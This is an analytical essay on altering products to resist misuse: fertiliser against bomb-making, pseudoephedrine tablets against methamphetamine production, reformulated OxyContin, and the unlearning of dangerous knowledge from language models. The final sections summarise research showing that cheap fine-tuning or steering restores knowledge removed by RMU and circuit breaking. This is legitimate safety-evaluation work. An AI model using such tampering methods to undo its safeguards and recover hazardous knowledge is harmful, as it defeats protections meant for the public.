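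Barbero told the Senate in December 2012 that Pakistan's producers had been "less than cooperative" and had made only minor changes to packaging, tracking and marketing. He wanted them to dye the fertiliser itself, so that border guards could distinguish it from harmless white powders such as soap. Dye does not make fertiliser less explosive, but it would have been much quicker to introduce than a new formula.

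Fatima's plans in Indiana gave the Americans more leverage. A company linked to the group hoped to build a fertiliser plant there with $1.3 billion in tax-free bonds. After a newspaper reported this in January 2013, Governor Mike Pence suspended the state's support. Barbero later told The Washington Times (2013) that Fatima had changed its attitude around February, partly because of Pence's decision.

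At the end of that month, Dawn's *Pakistani firm makes IED proof fertiliser* (2013) cited diplomatic sources who said that Fatima had invented a fertiliser nobody could turn into bomb material. A company spokesman claimed only that the formula was "much less explosive" than CAN, and declined to give details. American officials had still not tested it in May, when Pence withdrew the state's support entirely, according to the Associated Press's *Indiana withdraws support for fertilizer plant*.

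Fatima made faster progress with distribution. By June 2013, according to Barbero, it was selling CAN in yellow bags with numbers it could trace through a central database. It had closed some suspect distributors, stopped sales in both border provinces and recalled the CAN already there. Barbero thought the company was sincere about the new formula too, and it had agreed to joint tests with the United States.

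In April 2014 Pence reopened talks about the plant. In a statement published in Inside INdiana Business' *State to Revisit Fertilizer Plant Project* (2014), he said American defence experts had finished a second series of tests and considered Fatima's efforts "commendable", but he gave no test results and described the formula as experimental. A spokesman for Duncan Hunter, a congressman who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, told The Washington Times (2014) that Fatima was "not there yet" and that Indiana should make no deal until the company could prove its fertiliser would not explode.

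### The Sandia formula

In April 2013, Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, said that its engineer Kevin Fleming had developed a fertiliser that fed plants but could not detonate. Fleming had spent years training soldiers to recognise improvised bombs. His formula used a cheap by-product of steelmaking that was supposed to turn the ammonium nitrate into harmless compounds if anyone tampered with it.

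The formula appeared to meet most of the 1998 committee's criteria. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Fertilizer that fizzles in a homemade bomb could save lives*, the fertiliser would cost no more to produce than ordinary ammonium nitrate and would improve the alkaline soils common in Afghanistan. A colleague of Fleming's had confirmed the chemical reaction in a small laboratory trial. Sandia chose not to patent the formula and made it freely available, hoping manufacturers would adopt it sooner.

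Sandia could not test bombs, so JIEDDO ran the first official trial. Its scientists set off two small bombs at a secret range near Washington, one made with ordinary fertiliser and one with Sandia's, while a Washington Post reporter watched. According to the reporter's story, which the Press Herald reprinted, the new formula reduced the blast pressure by only about 5 per cent, and the bomb blew a hole through the steel plate beneath it. Bob Best, who led the team, said, "This was not a success."

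The Pentagon's test was a single trial of one batch, and a later version might have done better. In August 2013 Fleming still said the formula worked in the laboratory, but The World's *Breakthrough on Effort to Create Non-Explosive Fertilizer* (2013) described the research as early-stage and not proven practical on an industrial scale. No manufacturer appears to have adopted the formula since, so insurgents have had no reason to try to defeat it. The Pentagon's test is the only known evidence of its strength.

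Giving the formula away may have slowed its adoption, because no company could recover the cost of years of crop trials and safety tests by selling the product exclusively. Honeywell, the American industrial group, by contrast, patented its own less explosive fertiliser, spent a decade testing it and obtained a government certification that limits a manufacturer's liability if terrorists attack.

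### What farmers lost and soldiers gained

Most of the fertiliser smuggled into Afghanistan probably ended up on fields. American officials estimated that smugglers brought in enough CAN in 2010 to make at least 140,000 bombs, more than eight times the number of bomb incidents in 2011. The ban on CAN therefore took it away from many more farmers than bomb-makers.

Sources disagree about how much this hurt farmers. Goodman testified that neither country's farmers used much CAN, and that the urea on offer to Afghans was more effective. Ahmad Ali Khan, a researcher at Pakistan's National Fertilizer Development Centre, disagreed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*. He said that urea suits dry, unirrigated land badly, and that a similar ban in Pakistan's tribal areas had devastated farmers. An Afghan agriculture official told the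 newspaper that CAN had been cheaper than urea before 2009 but had since become too expensive. Both accounts could be true. CAN made up less than a tenth of the fertiliser used in Pakistan but suited some areas well, so the loss could have been small nationally and severe in dry districts near the border.

Some farmers in those districts ignored the rules. IRIN's *Pakistan* (2010) describes men using donkeys to take banned fertiliser around an army checkpoint, hoping to sell it to farmers in Bajaur, a tribal area on the border. Richard Scott, who had worked with farmers in the Afghan province of Helmand since the 1970s, warned that more expensive fertiliser could also push people into growing opium, because opium traders offered good credit to buy it. This was a prediction, and high opium prices already gave farmers a reason to switch.

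It is equally hard to measure how much the controls helped soldiers, because insurgents could also make bombs with another chemical, which Pakistan's match and textile industries legally imported. In the year to December 2012, its share of the bombs that investigators examined rose from 13 to 23 per cent. An American officer told a conference in Islamabad that by May 2013 it was the main ingredient in 45 per cent of homemade bombs, compared with 47 per cent for CAN. Dawn reported that Pakistan's army chief, Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, argued at the same conference that terrorists switched ingredients as his country tightened its control of CAN.

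The timing gives Kayani some support, since the other chemical's share began its steady rise at about the time Fatima said it had stopped supplying Khyber-Pakhtunkhwa. But Barbero testified that insurgents considered the other chemical more powerful, so some might have switched anyway. He said in June 2013 that the number of bombs had fallen, but called the evidence "pretty anecdotal". Even if Fatima had perfected its formula that spring and replaced every sack of CAN in the region, the change would have affected fewer than half of the homemade bombs.

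### Controls on sale

Later rules mostly followed the 1998 committee in regulating buyers. In August 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed that anyone buying or selling ammonium nitrate in the United States register with the government, which would check their names against its list of suspected terrorists. Sellers would keep records of each transaction for two years and report thefts within 24 hours. The department expected the scheme to cover about 86,000 buyers and 4,300 sellers, and to cost between $300 million and $1 billion over ten years.

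Congress had called for such a scheme in 2007, but by 2012 it was planning to cut the budget of the office writing the rule. The department had still not issued a final rule in 2021, ten years after proposing one. In the meantime, many American farmers had stopped using ammonium nitrate. It made up about 9 per cent of fertiliser use when the National Research Council reported. According to *Dangerous chemical in Texas explosion poorly regulated*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, only 2 per cent of American fertiliser sales since 2010 contained it. These figures suggest that most American farmers had good alternatives. Restricting sales harms such farmers far less than it harmed those on the Afghan border.

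Checks on buyers can fail too. Before Anders Behring Breivik bombed the centre of Oslo in July 2011, killing eight people, he set up a fake farming business to buy fertiliser in bulk without arousing suspicion. American bootleggers had used sham perfume companies in much the same way. A 2019 EU regulation, aimed at both casual buyers and impostors, bars the general public from buying ammonium nitrate above a set strength, a limit that also covers CAN. Farmers and other professionals can still buy it, but sellers must ask them for proof of identity and details of their business, and report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours.

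## Cold tablets made hard to turn into methamphetamine

Governments resorted to checking fertiliser buyers because nobody could find a good enough way to alter the fertiliser. The American government restricted sales of cold tablets first, and drug companies then altered the tablets, partly hoping to escape the restrictions.

The tablets contain pseudoephedrine, which clears a blocked nose but is also essential to most home recipes for methamphetamine, a highly addictive stimulant. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 moved the tablets behind the pharmacy counter. Customers must show photo identification, and pharmacies record their names and addresses. Each customer may buy at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days, according to Pharmacy Times' *Reduction in Meth Lab Seizures Following Adoption of Meth-Resistant NEXAFED* (2015), a sponsored article about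 one of the altered tablets.

Producers adapted by recruiting groups of people who each bought the legal limit, and by moving from large laboratories to small ones that needed less pseudoephedrine. The small laboratories were harder to find and brought fires and toxic waste into crowded neighbourhoods. Most states that had tracked sales electronically for more than a year still saw the number of laboratories rise, according to the journalist Jonah Engle. Oregon, Mississippi and more than 70 cities and counties, mostly in Missouri, went further and required a prescription. Drug companies also sold remedies with a different decongestant, but some dissatisfied patients returned them to the pharmacy.

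### What the makers promised

Pfizer, which owned the Sudafed brand until 2006, had already spent between $15 million and $25 million trying to make a tablet that nobody could turn into methamphetamine. Pfizer executive Steven Robins said in 2005 that the company gave up because it had to satisfy drug regulators each time it changed the tablet, while illicit producers had no such rules and "could move a lot more quickly" (CBS News, *In fight against crystal meth, a focus on chemistry*).

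Two smaller companies brought out altered tablets in 2012. Westport Pharmaceuticals, based near St. Louis, began selling Zephrex-D. Acura Pharmaceuticals followed in December with Nexafed, and said its technology "disrupts the conversion" of pseudoephedrine into methamphetamine. Both companies said their tablets would relieve a cold as usual but trap the pseudoephedrine if someone tried to extract it.

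Acura was more cautious in its claims than Westport. The first version of Nexafed could still yield some methamphetamine, and in mid-2013 the company announced an improved version that, according to its initial tests, could yield none. Westport claimed from the start that nobody could use its product to make the drug. In May 2013 it announced that a producer would have to buy $450 worth of Zephrex-D to make a single dose, which sold on the street for about $30. If that was right, making methamphetamine from the tablets could never be profitable, because the tablets alone would cost 15 times the drug's street price.

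### The dispute with the DEA

In March 2012, Westport asked the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to exempt Zephrex-D from the behind-the-counter sales rules so that shops could sell it from open shelves. The agency refused in December. In April 2013, six members of Congress from Missouri, five Republicans and a Democrat, urged it to reconsider.

The DEA instead challenged the company's advertising. On 6 May 2013, James Shroba, the acting head of its St. Louis office, told Westport in a letter that the claims of resistance were wrong because government chemists had made methamphetamine from the tablets. According to the Daily Herald's *DEA disagrees with firm’s meth-resistant claims*, Shroba did not order the company to withdraw the claims but planned to tell police in Missouri about the results.

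Westport did not deny that the chemists had succeeded. Its spokeswoman, Emilie Dolan, said they could extract only very small amounts, so a dose would cost $250 to $500, or 10 to 20 times the street price. The company also cited the Missouri Narcotics Officers Association, which said it had not found Zephrex-D in any illicit laboratory, according to *DEA Says New Cold Medicine Can be Used to Make Meth*. David Starkey, of the group Stop Meth, Not Meds, told radio station KRMG that the government had used a sophisticated laboratory that an ordinary addict could not match.

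Westport and the DEA could both have been right, because Westport was arguing about how much extraction would cost and the DEA about whether it was possible at all. Jason Grellner, a Missouri narcotics detective who supported the new tablets, explained to Engle that only possibility matters under federal law. If anyone can extract even a little pseudoephedrine from a product, however impractically, pharmacies must treat it like every other pseudoephedrine product. Denatured alcohol would also fail such a test, because some drinkable alcohol can be recovered from it.

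Grellner nevertheless thought the DEA's caution was sensible, because producers had got round each earlier control. But the refusal meant that customers still had to queue at the counter and show identification for the new tablets, which removed the best reason to choose them. It also gave the large manufacturers a reason to wait. Johnson & Johnson's consumer medicines company told Engle that it knew of no technology that had proven effective, and pointed out that the DEA had not recognised one.

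### Who tested the tablets

In *The advent of a new pseudoephedrine product to combat methamphetamine abuse*, Brzeczko, Leech and Stark (2013) tested Nexafed against Sudafed by imitating illicit producers. They reported that Nexafed limited the extraction of pseudoephedrine or its conversion into methamphetamine, and that it delivered the medicine as well as Sudafed did. The study's index entry records funding from outside the American government but does not name the funder. The sponsored article in Pharmacy Times bases most of its claims about the tablet's resistance on this study. Westport described the tests behind its $450 figure as independent, but announced the result itself.

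The DEA's own forensic laboratories ran its tests at public expense. Presley, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) made the most direct comparison in *Efficiency of extraction and conversion of pseudoephedrine to methamphetamine*, testing both altered tablets and an ordinary one. They concluded that illicit chemists could readily obtain similar yields from products with and without the claimed resistance. Their abstract does not name a funder either, so it is unclear whether an interested company paid for the work.

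If yields are similar, the cost of a dose should be similar too, so Westport's $450 cannot be right for a producer as capable as Presley's team, though it could have been right for a less capable one. Acura's chief executive, Bob Jones, told CBS News that the average producer was "simply following a recipe", but that some very smart chemists might already be working on his tablets. Once a skilled person has worked out a recipe, others can copy it freely, though they still have to treat each tablet. Acura monitored the websites where people published such recipes.

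As with fertiliser, there was no settled way to test a company's claim. Jones said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not dealt with the question before, and that it was unclear which tests would demonstrate resistance or what a label could say about it. According to The Tan Sheet's *PSE Product Makes “Highly” Tamper-Resistant Claim With 100% Out Of Reach* (2014), Westport was calling Zephrex-D "highly" resistant by June 2014, but the claim was not increasing its market share.

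### Pharmacies and local laws

Many shops stocked the new tablets but kept selling the old ones. Seven months after its launch, Nexafed was in 1,400 of the country's roughly 65,000 pharmacies. Engle later counted at least 2,600 pharmacies selling Nexafed and more than 15,000 selling Zephrex-D, including Walmart's. Stocking both kinds did little to prevent misuse, because a methamphetamine producer could still buy ordinary tablets in the same shop.

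A few retailers therefore removed the ordinary tablets. Fruth, a pharmacy chain in West Virginia, began replacing other pseudoephedrine products with Nexafed in 2013. Its director of pharmacy, Craig Kimble, called this "somewhat of a risky move" because the large chains still sold the standard versions. Pharmacy Times reported that by January 2015, Rite Aid, CVS and Walgreens had also stopped selling ordinary single-ingredient pseudoephedrine tablets in West Virginia and nearby communities.

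Some local governments gave the altered tablets a legal advantage, which the DEA had refused to do. Franklin and Jefferson Counties in Missouri required a prescription for pseudoephedrine but exempted tamper-resistant products such as Nexafed and Zephrex-D. Customers there could buy these without seeing a doctor, although the federal counter controls still applied. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, objected that such exemptions created a "government-sponsored monopoly". Its members had an interest in saying so, but the objection has some force if the exempted tablets were no harder to convert into methamphetamine than the others.

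Sales of Nexafed stayed small. Engle put the pseudoephedrine business at more than half a billion dollars a year. Acura Pharmaceuticals (2015) reported company-wide net product sales of $357,000 in the first quarter of 2015, up from $39,000 a year earlier. Even if all of that came from Nexafed, it was well under 1 per cent of the market. Larger companies later took an interest. Pink Sheet's *Perrigo Deal Makes Extraction-Resistant PSE A Two-Player Competition* reports that Perrigo, which makes shops' own-brand medicines, acquired the rights to Highland Pharmaceuticals' tamper-resistant formulation, the only one still available for licensing, and would compete with Bayer.

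### Fewer laboratories, but little less methamphetamine

The strongest claims for the tablets come from the sponsored article in Pharmacy Times. It reports that the number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 88 per cent in Campbell County, Tennessee, and by 90 per cent in Scott County, Tennessee, after Nexafed became the only pseudoephedrine product in the counties' pharmacies. It also reports that police seized 40 per cent fewer laboratories in West Virginia, where many retailers had switched to resistant tablets.

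These figures are weak evidence that the tablets were responsible. The Tennessee figures come from a report that covers seizures only up to March 2014, and in a small county a handful of cases can greatly change the percentage. The article does not compare these counties with similar ones that kept the ordinary tablets. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look, and producers could have bought their tablets in the next county. Still, a real fall would be compatible with Presley's results. If most producers followed recipes written for ordinary tablets, the new tablets could have stopped them for a time, even though a skilled chemist could convert both kinds.

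Even complete success would have had little effect on the supply of methamphetamine. In 2012 the DEA estimated that 80 per cent of the methamphetamine in the United States came from Mexico. Mexico had banned pseudoephedrine, and the cartels had switched to a large-scale process that did not need it. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) cites earlier studies which found that restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients affected prices only briefly, because producers switched to uncontrolled ingredients.

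Grellner thought that dealing with pseudoephedrine could end home laboratories, but he told CBS News, "It is not the key to ending the methamphetamine problem." Users who switched from home-made to imported methamphetamine would be taking the same drug, but their families and neighbours would face fewer fires and explosions. That gain would be worthwhile, though much smaller than some of the advertising implied.

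### OxyContin, reformulated in 2010

OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, provides much better evidence about what users do when a drug company alters a product they misuse. It contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, and releases it over 12 hours. People who tampered with the original pill could take the whole dose at once, which made it especially addictive and dangerous. In 2010 OxyContin's manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a pill that was much harder to tamper with, and that August it stopped supplying pharmacies with the old one.

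Because Purdue was the only legal producer of OxyContin, the old pill soon largely disappeared across the country. By January 2011 it accounted for 7.4 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions. The makers of Nexafed and Zephrex-D never had such control over the supply of ordinary cold tablets.

The new pill made misuse less common. In a national survey, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. People could still swallow too many pills, and those who no longer wanted OxyContin could look for another opioid. Over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little in the previous decade.

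### Measuring the move to heroin

The rise in heroin deaths could have had other causes. States were also closing corrupt pain clinics and monitoring prescriptions more closely, and comparing the years before and after 2010 cannot separate the effects of these policies from those of the new pill. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. The new pill arrived everywhere at once, but it should have had the largest effect where misuse of the old one had been most common. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people aged 12 or over who reported misusing OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island.

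Their basic model, in simplified notation, is

D(s,t) = a(s) + g(t) + b(t) × M(s) + e(s,t).

D(s,t) is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M(s) is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the change, in percentage points. The term a(s) accounts for lasting differences between states, g(t) accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a particular year, such as a change in the heroin supply, and e(s,t) is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, b(t), measures how many extra heroin deaths went with each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009.

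b(t) stayed close to zero in every year before 2010, then rose suddenly after the new pill arrived and kept growing through 2012 and 2013. This suggests that states with more misuse were not already heading for a heroin problem. The comparison still assumes that nothing else after 2010 affected high-misuse states in particular. To test this, the researchers checked whether broader opioid policies could have caused the rise in heroin deaths. If they had, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted the rise, but it did not. Excluding Florida, where the authorities had closed many clinics, also made little difference.

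By 2013, states had between 2.2 and 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, depending on which other factors the model included. A full point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. In the simplest version of the model, a state one standard deviation above another in earlier misuse (roughly a quarter of a point) had 0.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000, when the average had been about 1.1. The researchers also calculated the effect from the misuse that the new pill prevented. Each percentage-point fall led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000, which implies that the new pill may have caused as much as 80 per cent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

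Only a minority of people who misused OxyContin seem to have moved to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of that third, or about 35 people, had chosen heroin. Heroin is more lethal, however, so even a small movement towards it can cancel the benefit of a large fall in misuse. The researchers found no net change in total overdose deaths up to 2013, although their estimates for prescription opioids were imprecise. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached a similar conclusion with different methods in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They found that heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, the month after the old pill was withdrawn, and that each opioid death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

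Two of the three researchers on the Alpert study had funding from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a federal agency, and the Bing Center for Health Economics. Neither funder sold a competing pill, so the study is easier to trust than much of the evidence on cold tablets.

### After 2013

Alpert told the American Economic Association in *The heroin balloon* (2018) that the new pill might still have a long-term benefit, because fewer people might become addicted if it was less attractive to misuse. Her co-authors Powell and Pacula extended the same comparison to 2017 in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021) and found no sign of that benefit. Admissions for heroin treatment rose faster in the more exposed states, even among people who had never had treatment before.

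Total overdose deaths rose too. In 2017, a state with one standard deviation more exposure to the change had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people. Powell and Pacula think that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers met the demand with fentanyl, a cheap and very potent synthetic opioid that later also reached cocaine users. This study also had funding from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020). The estimate for 2017 is less secure than the one for 2013 because other events had more time to affect it.

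Other researchers give the new pill less of the blame. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the evidence on causes limited and mixed, and notes research that found people were switching to heroin before 2010. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, examined 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia. Most of the opioid tablets sent there were not OxyContin. Total shipments began to fall in the third quarter of 2011, and that date fitted the growing share of deaths from illegal opioids better than the date of the new pill did. The two dates are only a year apart, and a study of one state cannot use the comparison between states that makes the Alpert study persuasive. Still, the study suggests that the 80 per cent estimate is too high for some places.

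Legal substitutes may explain part of the delay. In *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) found that some users first moved to Opana ER, a similar prescription opioid that was still easy to misuse. By January 2012 the growth in Opana ER use equalled about 41 per cent of the fall in OxyContin use. Its maker introduced a tamper-resistant version the next month, and more users then moved to heroin in states where Opana ER had been popular. The researchers estimate that without the switch to Opana ER, heroin deaths would have grown by up to a third less between 2009 and 2016 in states with the same initial use of OxyContin. They advise governments to consider every likely substitute before a company alters such a drug, and to steer users towards the least harmful ones, such as methadone and buprenorphine.

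## Language models made to forget

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained language model while keeping everything else. This is possible in principle because a model can explain photosynthesis or draft a contract without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous. Drug companies didn't have this option with cold tablets, which need their pseudoephedrine to work, so they could only try to make the ingredient hard to extract. Researchers first wanted unlearning for privacy, so that a company could remove someone's data from a model without retraining it from scratch, and later applied it to dangerous subjects.

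### Two goals in one objective

The developer collects two sets of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set covers what it should keep. Further training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = L(forget) + α × L(retain).

L(forget) falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and L(retain) falls as its performance on the retain set gets closer to the original. α sets the balance between them. A high α keeps the model useful but may leave more of the dangerous knowledge, while a low α risks harming abilities the model was meant to keep.

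Methods differ mainly in how they define worse performance. Some target the model's answers. The simplest of these reverses ordinary training to increase the model's errors on the forget set. Others in this group train the model to give wrong answers, to say it doesn't know, or to treat every possible answer as equally likely.

Other methods work on what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer of nodes produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to work out the reply. Let h be the activations that a piece of text produces in the altered model, and h₀ the activations it produced in the original. In a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the two terms are

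L(forget) = ‖h − c × u‖² and L(retain) = ‖h − h₀‖²,

where u is a random direction and c is a number that sets how far to push. On dangerous text, training drags the activations towards a point that means nothing to the later layers. On harmless text, it holds them where they were. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method under the name CUT, together with the WMDP-Bio test. Their version did not use a random direction. It compared the model's activations when a prompt called it a novice with those when a prompt called it an expert.

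Circuit breaking is a close relative of RMU. Its forget term is

L(forget) = max(0, cos(h, h₀)).

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes it towards 0 until the new activations no longer resemble the originals. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed the method to interrupt harmful replies of every kind, whatever the prompt. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights, it cut the average rate of harmful replies in their tests from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent and barely affected the quality of ordinary ones. The tests did not include attacks that change the model's weights.

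*K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, also describes methods that do not change the model's weights but intervene while it runs, for example by corrupting the question. These methods preserve general ability, but users of an open-weight model can leave them out, just as they can leave out filtering software.

### RMU's first results

Each WMDP-Bio question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Li and colleagues' method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent. The model lost only 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The larger Yi-34B lost 45 points on WMDP-Bio and about 4 on MMLU. One of the older methods they tried lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score by just 6 points but reduced its conversation score to the bottom of the scale.

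The knowledge also seemed hard to recover by prompting the model. For one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, an automated search took fewer than 50 steps to find wording that made the original Yi-34B answer. The altered model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

However, Zephyr also became much worse at the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) links such damage to how much internal structure the forgotten knowledge shares with the knowledge the developer wants to keep. If so, the legitimate subjects closest to the dangerous one will be the hardest to spare.

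Li and colleagues suggested giving the altered model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Like the American alcohol rules, this plan combines an altered product with checks on buyers, but it requires the company to keep the original weights private. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not stop people from restoring the removed knowledge in open models.

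### Telling hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge

Researchers can test whether unlearning has deleted knowledge or only hidden it by comparing the altered model with one trained from scratch without the material. They give both models the same further training. If the altered model then does better on the forgotten material, some of that material must still have been in its weights.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories and are small enough to retrain many times. They trained a classifier on 50,000 pictures in ten categories, then used various unlearning methods to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They also trained a new classifier without those 500 pictures.

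The researchers chose unusual pictures because a correct answer on a typical one would not show whether the classifier remembered it. A classifier that has seen thousands of other aeroplanes will recognise a typical aeroplane whether or not that picture was in its training data. The retrained classifier labelled slightly under half of the unusual pictures correctly, and several unlearned classifiers dropped to about the same level, so by that score alone, unlearning had worked.

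The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent for several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, while the retrained classifier stayed at about 50 per cent. Fine-tuning could not have taught either classifier what was in the forgotten pictures, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept that information. The results were similar with other sets of images and a larger classifier. Even TAR, a method designed to make language models resist fine-tuning, added no protection.

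Siddiqui and colleagues could largely predict which methods would fail from the distance

d = ‖θ(unlearned) − θ(original)‖,

where θ is the complete list of a model's weights. The most fragile methods had hardly moved the weights. When the researchers deliberately moved them further, either by adding random noise and then repairing the damage or by making distance part of the training objective, the classifiers resisted recovery much better. But the most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on new pictures, so lawful users would have paid for the protection.

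Developers of language models can rarely run the same test. Siddiqui's team had an exact list of pictures to remove, but nobody can list every document that contributed to a model's knowledge of virology. Retraining a leading model would also be very expensive.

### Recovery in language models

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduced a test for hidden knowledge that does not need a retrained model for comparison. The test uses facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After making a model forget all of these facts, the researchers taught it four-fifths of them again and tested it on the rest. Relearning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 does not reveal the year of another event, so if the model could then answer the remaining questions, the answers must still have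 been in its weights.

They defined complete removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the true answer to a question, θ is the original set of weights and U(θ) is the set after unlearning. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, even a perfect examination of the altered weights would give no clue to the answer.

None of the three methods the researchers tried on Llama 3 8B, including RMU, came close to removing the facts. After retraining on 628 facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered the forgotten facts.

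Unlearning held up better in one test, where the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it forget them. The model recovered less than 35 per cent of its accuracy with two of the three methods, but most of it with RMU. Facts that a model has learned recently may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, tests that use made-up facts will make unlearning look more durable than it is for the dangerous knowledge developers care about.

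Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed far less training to undo RMU. In their tests, RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent, but fine-tuning on ten examples, none of them from the forget set, raised it to 61.6. The same treatment raised the score of a model trained simply to refuse dangerous questions from 27.9 to 57.0, so by this measure RMU was no harder to reverse than refusal training. They also raised the RMU model's score to 64.7 without changing its weights, which means the technique could not have taught it anything.

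Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, testing eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ranked the methods by taking the fall in the WMDP-Bio score, subtracting the loss of general ability, and dividing the result by the largest possible fall, which would reduce the model to guessing. A perfect method would score 1. Circuit breaking did best, with 0.96, and RMU scored 0.84.

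Circuit breaking and RMU had both lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 70 to 26 per cent. After the most effective tampering, the circuit-breaking model scored 66 and the RMU model 57. The fine-tuning in these tests used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted tampering well, but it left the model barely able to write fluent text.

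At Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars for thousands of steps, sixteen steps would cost less than a dollar. A limit this cheap to remove might stop a casual user who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model, but it would not deter anyone seriously interested in the knowledge. The restored models may still be unable to help someone make a weapon, because, as Li and colleagues pointed out, a model can score well on WMDP without being able to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps.

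### Why the knowledge comes back

Many researchers think that unlearning makes superficial changes that hide an ability but leave it intact. Łucki and colleagues traced much of the effect of RMU, an unlearning method, to 0.9 per cent of the model's weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this idea by giving unlearning an advantage it would never have in practice. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with arithmetic models that had supposedly lost multiplication and division. A developer therefore cannot establish that an ability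 is gone by checking the model's answers, however thoroughly.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical account of the thin layer. They found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary a great deal in a few main directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly in a large number of minor ones, which hold more of the detail about particular facts. Unlearning mostly changed the main directions, and further training often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change there. Their approximate formula for the share that returns is

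R(k) ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ(k)² × T),

where σ(k)² is the variance of the activations in direction k, T is the number of steps of further training and c is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c × σ(k)² is 0.5 in a main direction. After ten steps, about 99 per cent of the change has been undone. In a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, the figure is only about 5 per cent.

The formula assumes that training is simple and linear, so it is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. It does fit one experiment in *RepSelect* (2026), which tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Changes in the high-variance directions seemed to produce more forgetting at first but survived further training less well.

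### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

If the old weights preserve the ability, a developer can try moving the altered behaviour into new ones. In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn Korean and then distilled it into a randomly initialised student. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, so it acquired the English but not the hidden Korean. When both models were then trained on Korean, the student learned it much more slowly than the teacher, and in some tests almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language.

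Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them through distillation. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) × θ(unlearned) + α × β × N,

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. Here α runs from 0, which leaves the model as it was, to 1, which wipes out the old weights entirely. A higher α makes the forgetting more durable but requires more computing to repair the model.

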